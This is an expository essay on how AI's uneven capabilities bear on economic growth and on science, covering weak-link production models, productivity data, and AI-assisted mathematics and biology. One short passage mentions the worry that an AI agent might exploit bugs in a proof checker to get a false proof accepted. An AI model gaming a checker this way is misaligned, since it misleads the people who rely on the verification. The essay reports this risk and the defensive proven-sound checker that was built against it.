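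A long-lasting gap can still close quickly. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who found that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. When engineers solved it, the whole system could move forward. Suppose a project has five essential steps, and a model succeeds 99% of the time at four of them but only 10% at the fifth. It will finish fewer than one project in ten. If only the fifth step improves, to 99%, the model will finish about 95% of projects.

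In Mollick's example of making presentation slides, AI could already summarise a book and choose what belonged on each slide, but it had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Better image generation removed this limit when Google's Nano Banana Pro became able to draw each slide as a complete picture with legible text. That exposed another problem, because the new slides still had flaws and users could not edit them.

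If general improvement makes the gaps unimportant, a model with a higher general score should be better at nearly everything, including work that nobody trained it for. AI should pass human standards in its weakest fields soon after its strongest, and AI that can replace a whole remote worker should arrive fairly suddenly. If Toner and Mollick are right instead, models that lead the general rankings will keep failing at some ordinary work. Employers will keep finding uses for people alongside AI, and those uses will change abruptly whenever a developer removes an obstacle.

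The evidence so far supports parts of both views. Gemini went from well below the human average on visual puzzles to above it in a single generation, and METR's ratings for judgment have risen within a year. But the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index still fell short of its standard for an employee. These results are better evidence of today's gaps than of where the gaps will be in five years.

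The choice of tests can bias the evidence about this trend in either direction. Epoch AI suspects that tests attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make weaknesses look more common than they are. METR thinks researchers may choose fields where they expect progress soon, which would make weaknesses look more short-lived than they are. METR's comparison also included very few fields with short horizons, so METR could not tell whether the weakest fields tend to catch up or stagnate.

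Coey thinks the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing. Coey also concludes that if capability is very uneven, AI will be far beyond people on average by the time its worst performance matches theirs, which matters whether or not the gap is growing. Judging AI by its worst tasks is therefore less cautious than it looks, because someone who waits for the last weakness to disappear will notice very late that AI has surpassed people on average.

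## Can unevenly capable AI transform the economy?

AI that does only some kinds of work very well could make a country noticeably richer. To cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, it would probably have to take over about four-fifths or more of the economy's work, measured by cost, including a lot of physical work. This estimate comes from simple models that leave out the possibility of AI speeding up invention, and it is not yet clear from US productivity figures whether the models are right.

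### Why unlimited software might add only 2%

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the computer permanently changed that rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what the computer should calculate.

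That decision is a weak link, an essential step whose poor performance limits the output of the whole process. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of economic development.

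Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn the idea into a production function, which is a formula for how much an economy produces. Slightly simplified, it is:

Y = [ Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and αᵢ is a weight for the task's importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Within a single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A robot can therefore replace a welder, but extra welding is a poor substitute for painting.

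The formula is easiest to understand when σ is 0.5, because it then becomes:

1/Y = Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ

The terms add up like the times for the stages of a journey, where a faster plane shortens the flight but not the drive to the airport. If any task stopped completely, its term would become infinite and total output would fall to zero, so every task is essential. The same is true at any elasticity of substitution below one. At one or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited.

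In a competitive economy, a group of tasks makes up the same share of the sum above as it does of total costs, s. If AI could do an unlimited amount of those tasks, their terms would drop to zero and leave 1 − s of the sum, so output would be multiplied by 1/(1 − s). For other elasticities, the multiplier is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table shows how many times larger the economy would become if nothing else changed.

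| Share of costs that AI covers | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.007 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.26 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work's share of GDP at one third, assuming it accounts for half of what workers earn. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by a little under a fifth.

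The results depend heavily on the elasticity, σ. If AI covered 95% of the economy, output would rise 20-fold with σ at 0.5 but less than threefold with σ at 0.25. Conversable Economist reports that in the journal version of Jones's essay, GDP rises by only 19% when AI replaces half of all inputs, which fits the formula if σ is 0.2.

Holding everything else fixed also means assuming that people produce nothing after AI takes over their work. If all the freed workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, output would be multiplied by a further 1/(1 − s). Covering half the economy would then quadruple output at an elasticity of 0.5, and multiply it by 2.5 at 0.25. The true effect should lie between these figures and those with no reallocation, since a redundant programmer cannot immediately work as an electrician.

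### How low is the elasticity?

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Economists have estimated how easily equipment replaces labour, and the studies that Jones and Tonetti cite put that elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits because some of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over new tasks, so they use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks.

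Their other evidence is the share of business income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment. It rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to about 3%, even though computers became far more powerful and more widespread. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on it as it got cheaper. These figures mostly predate the recent rush to build AI data centres, which could have reversed the trend.

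If AI is far more versatile than the computers of 2000, then in this model machines can do more of the tasks. That would move an economy down the table's rows, but the elasticity, which determines the column, could stay the same.

If the elasticity is low, companies that sell AI may also earn less than its usefulness suggests. Jones notes that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. Abundant AI services could be extremely useful and still earn only a small share of national income, as computing has.

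### Growth since 1950 without new automation

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much automation has contributed to past growth. They imagined that machines kept improving at the tasks they already did in 1950 but never took over new ones. In that scenario, US private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) between 1950 and 2023. Machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, but without new tasks they would only have produced more of what was already plentiful. Their share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of reaching 42%.

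If AI follows the same pattern, improving it at the tasks it already does best will add little to growth, and most of the gain will come from making it good enough at tasks that only people can do now.

The figure of 87% is much less certain than the general lesson. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this step the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate were half as high, machines' lead in the rate of improvement would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and nearly all the growth attributed to automation in the calculation would disappear.

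The calculation also requires that firms automate the tasks with high labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption by citing Moravec's paradox, which has been an unreliable guide to recent AI.

### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which automation leads to more automation. New ideas improve machines, the machines take over more tasks, including research, and the extra output pays for more ideas. They ran this model at two speeds.

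In the model, if machines improve as they have across private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

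The paper is a preliminary draft and its numbers keep changing. In the slower simulation, incomes in 2060 were 19% above the old trend in the January version and 13% above it in the March version. In slides from May, Jones raised the slower simulation's growth rates by about 0.1 percentage points. The faster simulation changed much more, with growth now reaching 13% by 2040. Income per person would then be about 3.2 times what the old trend would give.

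The draft includes a rough formula for whether growth eventually explodes:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43x) / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the assumed rate at which people get better at their work, and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate. The multiplier 1.43 comes from the elasticity of 0.3. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. Φ is about 0.98 when x is at its historical rate of 1.7%, and about 2.1 when x is at the computer industry's rate of roughly 4%.

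The tipping point is therefore a rate of 1.75%, almost exactly ChatGPT's estimate of the historical rate. If that estimate is slightly off, the economy could be on either side of the tipping point, so the model does not rule out an explosion. Which side it is on would matter little for several decades, because growth accelerates very slowly near the tipping point.

A permanent gap in AI's abilities would also take a long time to matter. If machines could never do the last 3% of tasks, growth would eventually fall to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. At the slower speed, however, growth would look the same as under full automation for the first 75 years. During that time, it would depend on how quickly machines take over the other tasks that people still do.

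### How weak links affect a single job

When a machine takes over one of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the result. The worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do.

Suppose a job has two tasks and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. A worker who divides the day equally achieves a quality of 0.5 on both, so the product of the two qualities is 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.5, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and reach 1, which doubles the product to 0.5. Even a machine with a quality of 0.3, which is worse than the worker, would raise the product to 0.3, but one with a quality below 0.25 would lower it.

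AI can therefore be useful at tasks it does worse than people, if it isn't too bad at them and the worker uses the saved time well. Gans and Goldfarb also show that automating part of a job can raise the worker's pay, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Their results suggest that forecasts will overstate job losses if they only add up how many of a job's tasks AI can do.

Radiology fits this argument. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers if AI takes over all of their tasks.

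### Why gains can come suddenly

The order of tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. AI can do several steps in a row, called a chain, with a person checking only the final result. For example, a data scientist might choose a question, then let AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report. The data scientist would then check the report and present it.

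Take three steps that each take a person 20 minutes, or an hour in all. Suppose that the AI's own time costs nothing, that each check takes ten minutes and catches any mistake, and that the AI starts again after a failure. The expected human time, in minutes, is then:

| AI's success rate on each step | Checking every step | Checking after steps 2 and 3 | Checking only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
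| 50% | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 60% | 50 | 44 | 46 |
| 70% | 43 | 35 | 29 |
| 90% | 33 | 23 | 14 |

An improvement from 40% to 50% saves no time, because doing the work by hand is still at least as fast. An improvement from 60% to 70% saves 15 minutes if the company uses the quickest method at each level. The best way to organise the work also changes abruptly. Below 50%, it is best to do everything by hand. From 50% to about 62%, it is best to check after the second and third steps, and above that, only at the end. A company could therefore see little benefit from several generations of AI and then reorganise a whole department after the next one.

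My assumption that checks catch every mistake is generous, given that the consultants who used GPT-4 accepted many of its wrong answers.

Because of chaining, the position of a valley also matters. Suppose AI succeeds 90% of the time at four of a job's five steps and cannot do the remaining one. If that step comes last, AI can do the first four as a single chain, which takes about 15 minutes to check. If it comes in the middle, the work needs two chains and about 25 minutes of checking. For the same reason, Demirer and colleagues expect AI to help more with preparing lectures, where the suitable steps come together, than with tutoring, where they alternate with a student's questions. It can even make sense to give AI a step that a person does better, to avoid interrupting a chain.

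They tested these predictions by combining a US list of occupational tasks with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. The steps people gave to AI tended to be adjacent. Where AI's potential uses were scattered through a job, people used it for fewer of them. Similar steps were also more likely to go to AI in occupations where it did the neighbouring steps. The evidence fits the predictions, but a GPT model supplied the order of the steps, and the data describe current use rather than productivity gains.

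*Workflows and Automation* gives another reason why gains can be sudden. Doing one task often makes people better at related ones, so workers may keep doing some tasks that AI could do in order to stay good at those it can't. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks therefore brings small gains, and automating the rest brings larger ones.

### Forecasts for the next ten years

The best-known low forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that he combined evidence on which tasks AI affects with estimates of how much it cuts their cost. According to Jones and Tonetti, he concluded that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points.

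After ten years, the economy would be about 1% more productive under one estimate and about 7% more productive under the other. In this kind of calculation, the total gain is roughly the share of costs that AI affects multiplied by the average saving. If AI saved 20% on average, it would have to affect 5% of costs to produce the 1% gain and 35% to produce the 7% gain. People who agree on how the economy works can therefore disagree this much because they expect firms to use AI for different numbers of tasks.

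Both estimates are based on what AI could do in 2024. They would be too low if AI has since become useful for many more tasks, as it has in business analysis and probably in law. Even the higher estimate implies an effect well short of an industrial revolution, about the size of the recent rise in US productivity growth.

### Could the weak links disappear faster?

Critics of the weak-link models argue that a firm can redesign a process so that it no longer needs the slow step. *Weak links strong predictions*, an episode of the economics podcast Empiricrafting, argues that substitution and reorganisation matter much more across a whole economy. A space shuttle can't fly without its seals, but customers can buy something else, and a better-organised competitor can replace a firm with a bottleneck.

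Jones and Tonetti's model allows for new ways of doing a task, such as replacing an ox and plough with a tractor, but its list of tasks is fixed, so firms cannot drop a task altogether. This probably makes the model too pessimistic about long periods. The problem is smaller over a few years, because reorganising takes time and money.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in the model, ideas improve all kinds of tasks together, whereas companies would direct research at the tasks holding them back. But firms have always had that incentive, so the historical rate of automation already reflects it. The objection holds only if AI makes such research more effective. Coey thinks it may, since AI can help scientists find and combine earlier work.

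Coey also proposes adding to the model digital workers whose numbers would grow with investment in AI. These workers could make a great difference to any task AI can learn to do. They would not help with a task that requires hands until robots can do it, because more digital workers would only add to the supply of work that was already plentiful.

The most optimistic criticism, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. Its forecast is around the end of this decade, while Jones's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. It also notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many different tasks.

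The forecast assumes that AI's progress at mental tasks will extend to physical ones, and so far the evidence for this is poor. Robots still fail at most household tasks, and self-driving software has improved far more slowly than AI's ability to write code. As Jones points out, self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race between driverless vehicles. A robot workforce by 2030 is possible, since the data are too old to exclude a sudden change, but it would require a sharp break with this record.

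Bayesian Investor is only partly right to argue that the elasticity will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The blog itself expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and a low elasticity would make that limit tighter. Conversable Economist adds that AI cannot simply multiply land, natural resources or political change.

Still, growth can explode despite weak links if automation advances fast enough, according to a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and co-authors described in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation has the same result. The main disagreement is therefore about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks.

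### What US figures showed by August 2026

The economist Chad Syverson reviewed the evidence for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American research organisation. US output per hour worked grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate continues for a decade, GDP per person will be 7% higher than it would have been at the 2010s rate. The increase in growth is substantial, but output per hour grew faster still, by nearly 3% a year, during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004.

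AI probably did not start the acceleration, which began when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy and coincided with a wave of new businesses and job changes after the pandemic. AI could be contributing now, because investment and use have grown rapidly since then. Given the timing, the rise of 0.7 points does little to confirm Aghion and Bunel's forecast, even though the forecast was for the same amount.

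Syverson also checked whether productivity had picked up more in the sectors that use AI most. Adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Sectors with higher adoption tended to have larger improvements, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, with low adoption and a large improvement. Excluding it makes the relationship more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping an inconvenient sector from such a small sample.

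The survey behind this comparison counts companies that have adopted AI, so a bank whose staff use it to tidy up emails counts the same as one that has rebuilt its lending around AI. If the models of chained work are right, only the second bank should see a large gain, so widespread adoption alone should not raise productivity much.

The figures also mix the effects of using AI with the effects of spending on it. By 2025, investment in AI infrastructure was large enough to show clearly in national statistics. A new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later puts it to good use. If the spending stopped, that part of GDP would disappear even if people kept using AI just as much.

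Spending on reorganisation has the opposite effect on the statistics. When a company pays staff to redesign its work around AI, their wages count as a cost, but the better organisation they create does not count as output. Measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, when the new organisation starts to raise output. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Syverson, with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, found that productivity could look worse than it was for well over a decade after earlier technologies arrived. Weak figures now would be poor evidence that AI is useless, though people could use the same argument to excuse almost any disappointing technology for years.

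Syverson concluded that AI had remarkably little effect on employment in its first couple of years, either positive or negative. Higher productivity doesn't necessarily reduce employment, because lower costs lead to lower prices and more sales, and people who lose work in one sector can find it in another. Earlier technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, and the labour market adjusted. Syverson is less confident that it could adjust to an increase of 5 to 10 points. An overall employment figure can also hide losses in particular occupations, and it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI crossed one of the thresholds at which firms reorganise.

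These figures are evidence against Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation as a description of the economy so far. In its March version, income per person was already growing 4.2% a year at the start, around 2020. Output per hour is a different measure, but its 2.2% growth rate is much closer to the slower simulation. Growth could still accelerate later.

### How much of the economy would AI have to cover?

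The weak-link formula can also be solved for the share of costs that AI would have to cover to produce a given gain. In the table, a 20-fold increase represents an industrial revolution because US income per person has grown by roughly that much over 150 years, at 2% a year.

| Increase in output | Elasticity | Share needed if freed workers and equipment stay idle | Share needed if they move and are equally productive |
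|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.25 | 88% | 41% |
| Twofold | 0.5 | 50% | 29% |
| 20-fold | 0.25 | 99.99% | 89% |
| 20-fold | 0.5 | 95% | 78% |

Even with the higher elasticity and perfectly mobile workers, a 20-fold increase requires AI and robots to cover nearly four-fifths of the economy. A doubling is much easier, and AI could achieve it while still being weak at many tasks.

AI that could do all cognitive work but nothing physical would cover about a third of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.3, GDP would rise by 19% if the displaced workers stayed idle, equivalent to nine years of ordinary growth, and by 78% in the best case, equivalent to 29 years. For people who now earn their living from cognitive work, this might be the largest economic change of their lives, whatever it did to GDP. But AI is still far from being able to do all cognitive work. In mid-2026, it failed at most complete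 freelance projects.

All these shares describe a one-time increase in output from AI doing unlimited amounts of today's tasks. They leave out new inventions, though cognitive work includes the research that produces them. If AI made researchers much better at inventing robots, medicines or sources of energy, it could strengthen weak links that it cannot replace directly. Some of the benefits, such as extra years of healthy life, would hardly appear in GDP.

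## Can unevenly capable AI transform science?

AI has already transformed research in pure mathematics. In six months of 2026, it helped resolve more of the best-known open problems than people had resolved in the previous three decades. It has also improved weather forecasts and made some steps in biology much faster. Medicine is changing more slowly, because better ideas do not shorten the trials that test them.

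### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers at which it equals zero, all have a real part of ½, apart from a family that mathematicians already understood. The positions of the zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur.

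This result is much stronger than one from six weeks earlier, in October, when an OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The October result limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x to roughly x^(7/8), whereas the Riemann hypothesis limits it to roughly √x. There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16. If we ignore smaller factors, the October result allows the estimate to be wrong by 100 trillion, and the Riemann hypothesis allows an error of only 100 million.

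Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, a list that includes this one, by the end of the year.

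Claude worked with the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes him as a prizewinner who had told an interviewer after university that his dream was to solve this problem. Alpöge says, in an account quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he was combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Many mathematicians see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover things that neither could alone. The name fits only partly, because the consultants whom researchers called centaurs kept control of their work throughout.

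### Why mathematics suits current AI

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and released no conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The certification rests on four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools then confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the reasoning. To know whether the hypothesis is true, a person therefore has to understand only its few-line statement, because computers can check the 17 million lines.

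Computers can also check proofs quickly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the quickest independent check took under four minutes on 64 processor threads. Anthropic notes in an account of its work on Fermat's Last Theorem that, without a computer checker, understanding a new proof well enough to trust it can take months or years.

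The checker also makes different mistakes from the model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts AI models, which are statistical, with Lean's checker, which applies logical rules literally. Fluent arguments misled many of the consultants who used GPT-4, but fluency has no effect on whether Lean accepts a proof.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had seen no agent try this unless someone told it to. He still built a checker that is mathematically proven never to accept a false proof, and the community used it on Alpöge's code.

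When a model's answers are easy to check, people can discard its failures and keep its successes, as with the deciphered Napoleonic letter. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released results on 372 of them in October, a success rate of 9%. They estimate, very roughly, that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000 on average. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total cost per result was about $1,100 to $11,000, far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

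Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some were valid proofs of wrongly translated problems. Many of the rest concerned little-known entries in an encyclopedia of number sequences. Mistranslation was less of a risk for the Riemann hypothesis, which has a short statement that experts had examined long before anyone proved it.

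### A third of the famous problems in six months

The wider record makes it unlikely that one famous proof was just a lucky match between a problem and a model. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent rate is about 16 times as high.

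The results are also more varied than one might expect from a machine good at searching. Only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems were counterexamples to a general claim, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by searching, which takes less insight than a general proof. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release.

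Breadth of knowledge seems to be part of the explanation. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model used this trick, along with two papers that build on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". Few people would know the trick and both problems.

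It is harder to judge how much of this work AI did without help. OpenAI posed thousands of problems to one model, which suggests that for most of them no mathematician guided the search as Alpöge did, but it published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. The October release also contained mistakes. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate.

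Counting solved problems doesn't measure how well AI can find good new ones, because people posed every problem on the list. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians have usually come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and that solving problems on an industrial scale could interrupt that process. If AI turns out to be poor at posing questions, mathematics could run short of good problems after a few spectacular years.

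### Systems that do only one thing

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence and can do almost nothing else, whereas Claude and GPT-6 can at least attempt most kinds of mental work. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take months or years, but AlphaFold's public database now contains over 200 million predictions. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

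AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because biologists had spent half a century working them out and putting them in a public archive. A regular contest also tested predictions against shapes that nobody had published yet. Predictions could therefore be checked easily, somewhat as in mathematics, but only because researchers had already done the experiments.

AlphaFold does not appear to have replaced this laboratory work. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found in 2025 that scientists who used it submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. More productive laboratories may have been quicker to adopt AlphaFold, so it may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result fits the weak-link model, in which making the output of one step abundant raises the value of the other steps. A predicted shape can help a scientist interpret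 unclear measurements or choose which protein to study next.

Weather forecasting suits a specialised system even better, because every forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. It was about as good as the official forecasts at predicting storm strength.

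An extra day's warning is immediately valuable because the center already issues forecasts and coastal towns already have evacuation plans. The model didn't need general intelligence to have this effect, but it did need satellites, weather stations and people the public trusts to give warnings.

### Designing proteins and searching for enzymes

General-purpose models are now being used in biology as well. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the general model did not achieve this alone. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature.

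An 11% success rate for designed proteins is good if testing is cheap. If the designs succeed or fail independently, a laboratory that tests 26 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds to its target. But a protein that binds in a dish may be useless or harmful in a patient, and finding that out takes much longer than testing 26 samples.

Anthropic's search for enzymes ran into a similar limit. The company said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Nobody knew in early October what the system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). A database search can find a new enzyme, but biologists usually need experiments to find out what it does.

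There is also a dispute over who made the discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search is weaker evidence of what AI agents can discover alone, but it would still show that they can process a huge amount of data in under a day.

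### When the slow step is a clinical trial

Medical research involves a lot of reading, which AI does well. A Cochrane review combines all the studies of a medical question to work out what the evidence supports. One Useful Thing describes a study in which researchers used GPT-4.1, now an old model, to reproduce and update 12 such reviews in two days, work that would normally take one person about 12 years. The system screened over 146,000 citations, extracted the data and ran the statistics, and was more accurate than human reviewers.

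It could not open supplementary files or write to scientists for unpublished results. These two gaps accounted for under 1% of the errors, but they meant that a person still had to finish the job. That figure may understate the problem, because unpublished results can differ systematically from published ones, and one large missing trial could change a review's conclusion. An AI agent with an email account could presumably send those requests today, but it would still have to wait for replies.

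Faster reviews do not create new evidence. Ethan Mollick argues in One Useful Thing that if AI finds promising drugs ten times faster, approval will become the bottleneck, because trials must recruit, treat and monitor actual patients and US regulators require human review.

This argument is right about the number of ideas but leaves out their quality. Suppose a country can run trials of 100 drugs a year and one drug in ten succeeds. Ten times as many candidates of the same quality would still lead to ten approvals. If AI chose better candidates, so that one in five succeeded, approvals would double with no extra trials. AI can therefore help with a slow step that it cannot do itself, provided it improves what goes into that step.

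There is much more evidence that AI increases the number of scientific ideas than that it improves their quality. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 versions of language models by having them propose answers to 155 open-ended scientific questions until they repeated themselves or stopped making sense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas per question, and 31 to 35 when it reasoned at length first. The strongest models varied most, producing many ideas on some questions and very few on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in the physics of materials and worse in nanoscience. Teams of models did better than any single model, so scientists may be able to reduce the unevenness by combining models with different strengths. But all these models are old, another AI model judged the answers, and nobody tried any of the proposed experiments.

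### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

In mathematics, which has no clinical trials, people still want to understand why a theorem is true. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after OpenAI's October release, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of the proofs settles the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards it for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

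It is sometimes unclear how a paper relates to its computer check. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem holds may therefore be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

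AI can also help people understand its proofs. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Rubinstein (2026) posted the second version of *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide written with three AI systems. It runs to 265 pages and still leaves 13 statements unproved, for which readers have to trust the Lean code. Defector reports that others have shortened that code to 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. A proof that looked hopelessly long in November could be teachable within a few years.

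How much the delay matters depends on what the proofs are for. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them breaks a limit on the speed of multiplying large numbers that had stood since the 1960s, but by too little to save noticeable time on any real computer. He expects practical benefits once people understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere, unless they are happy to leave both steps to AI too. If AI could do both, human understanding would no longer limit progress, though many mathematicians would feel that the subject had lost its point.

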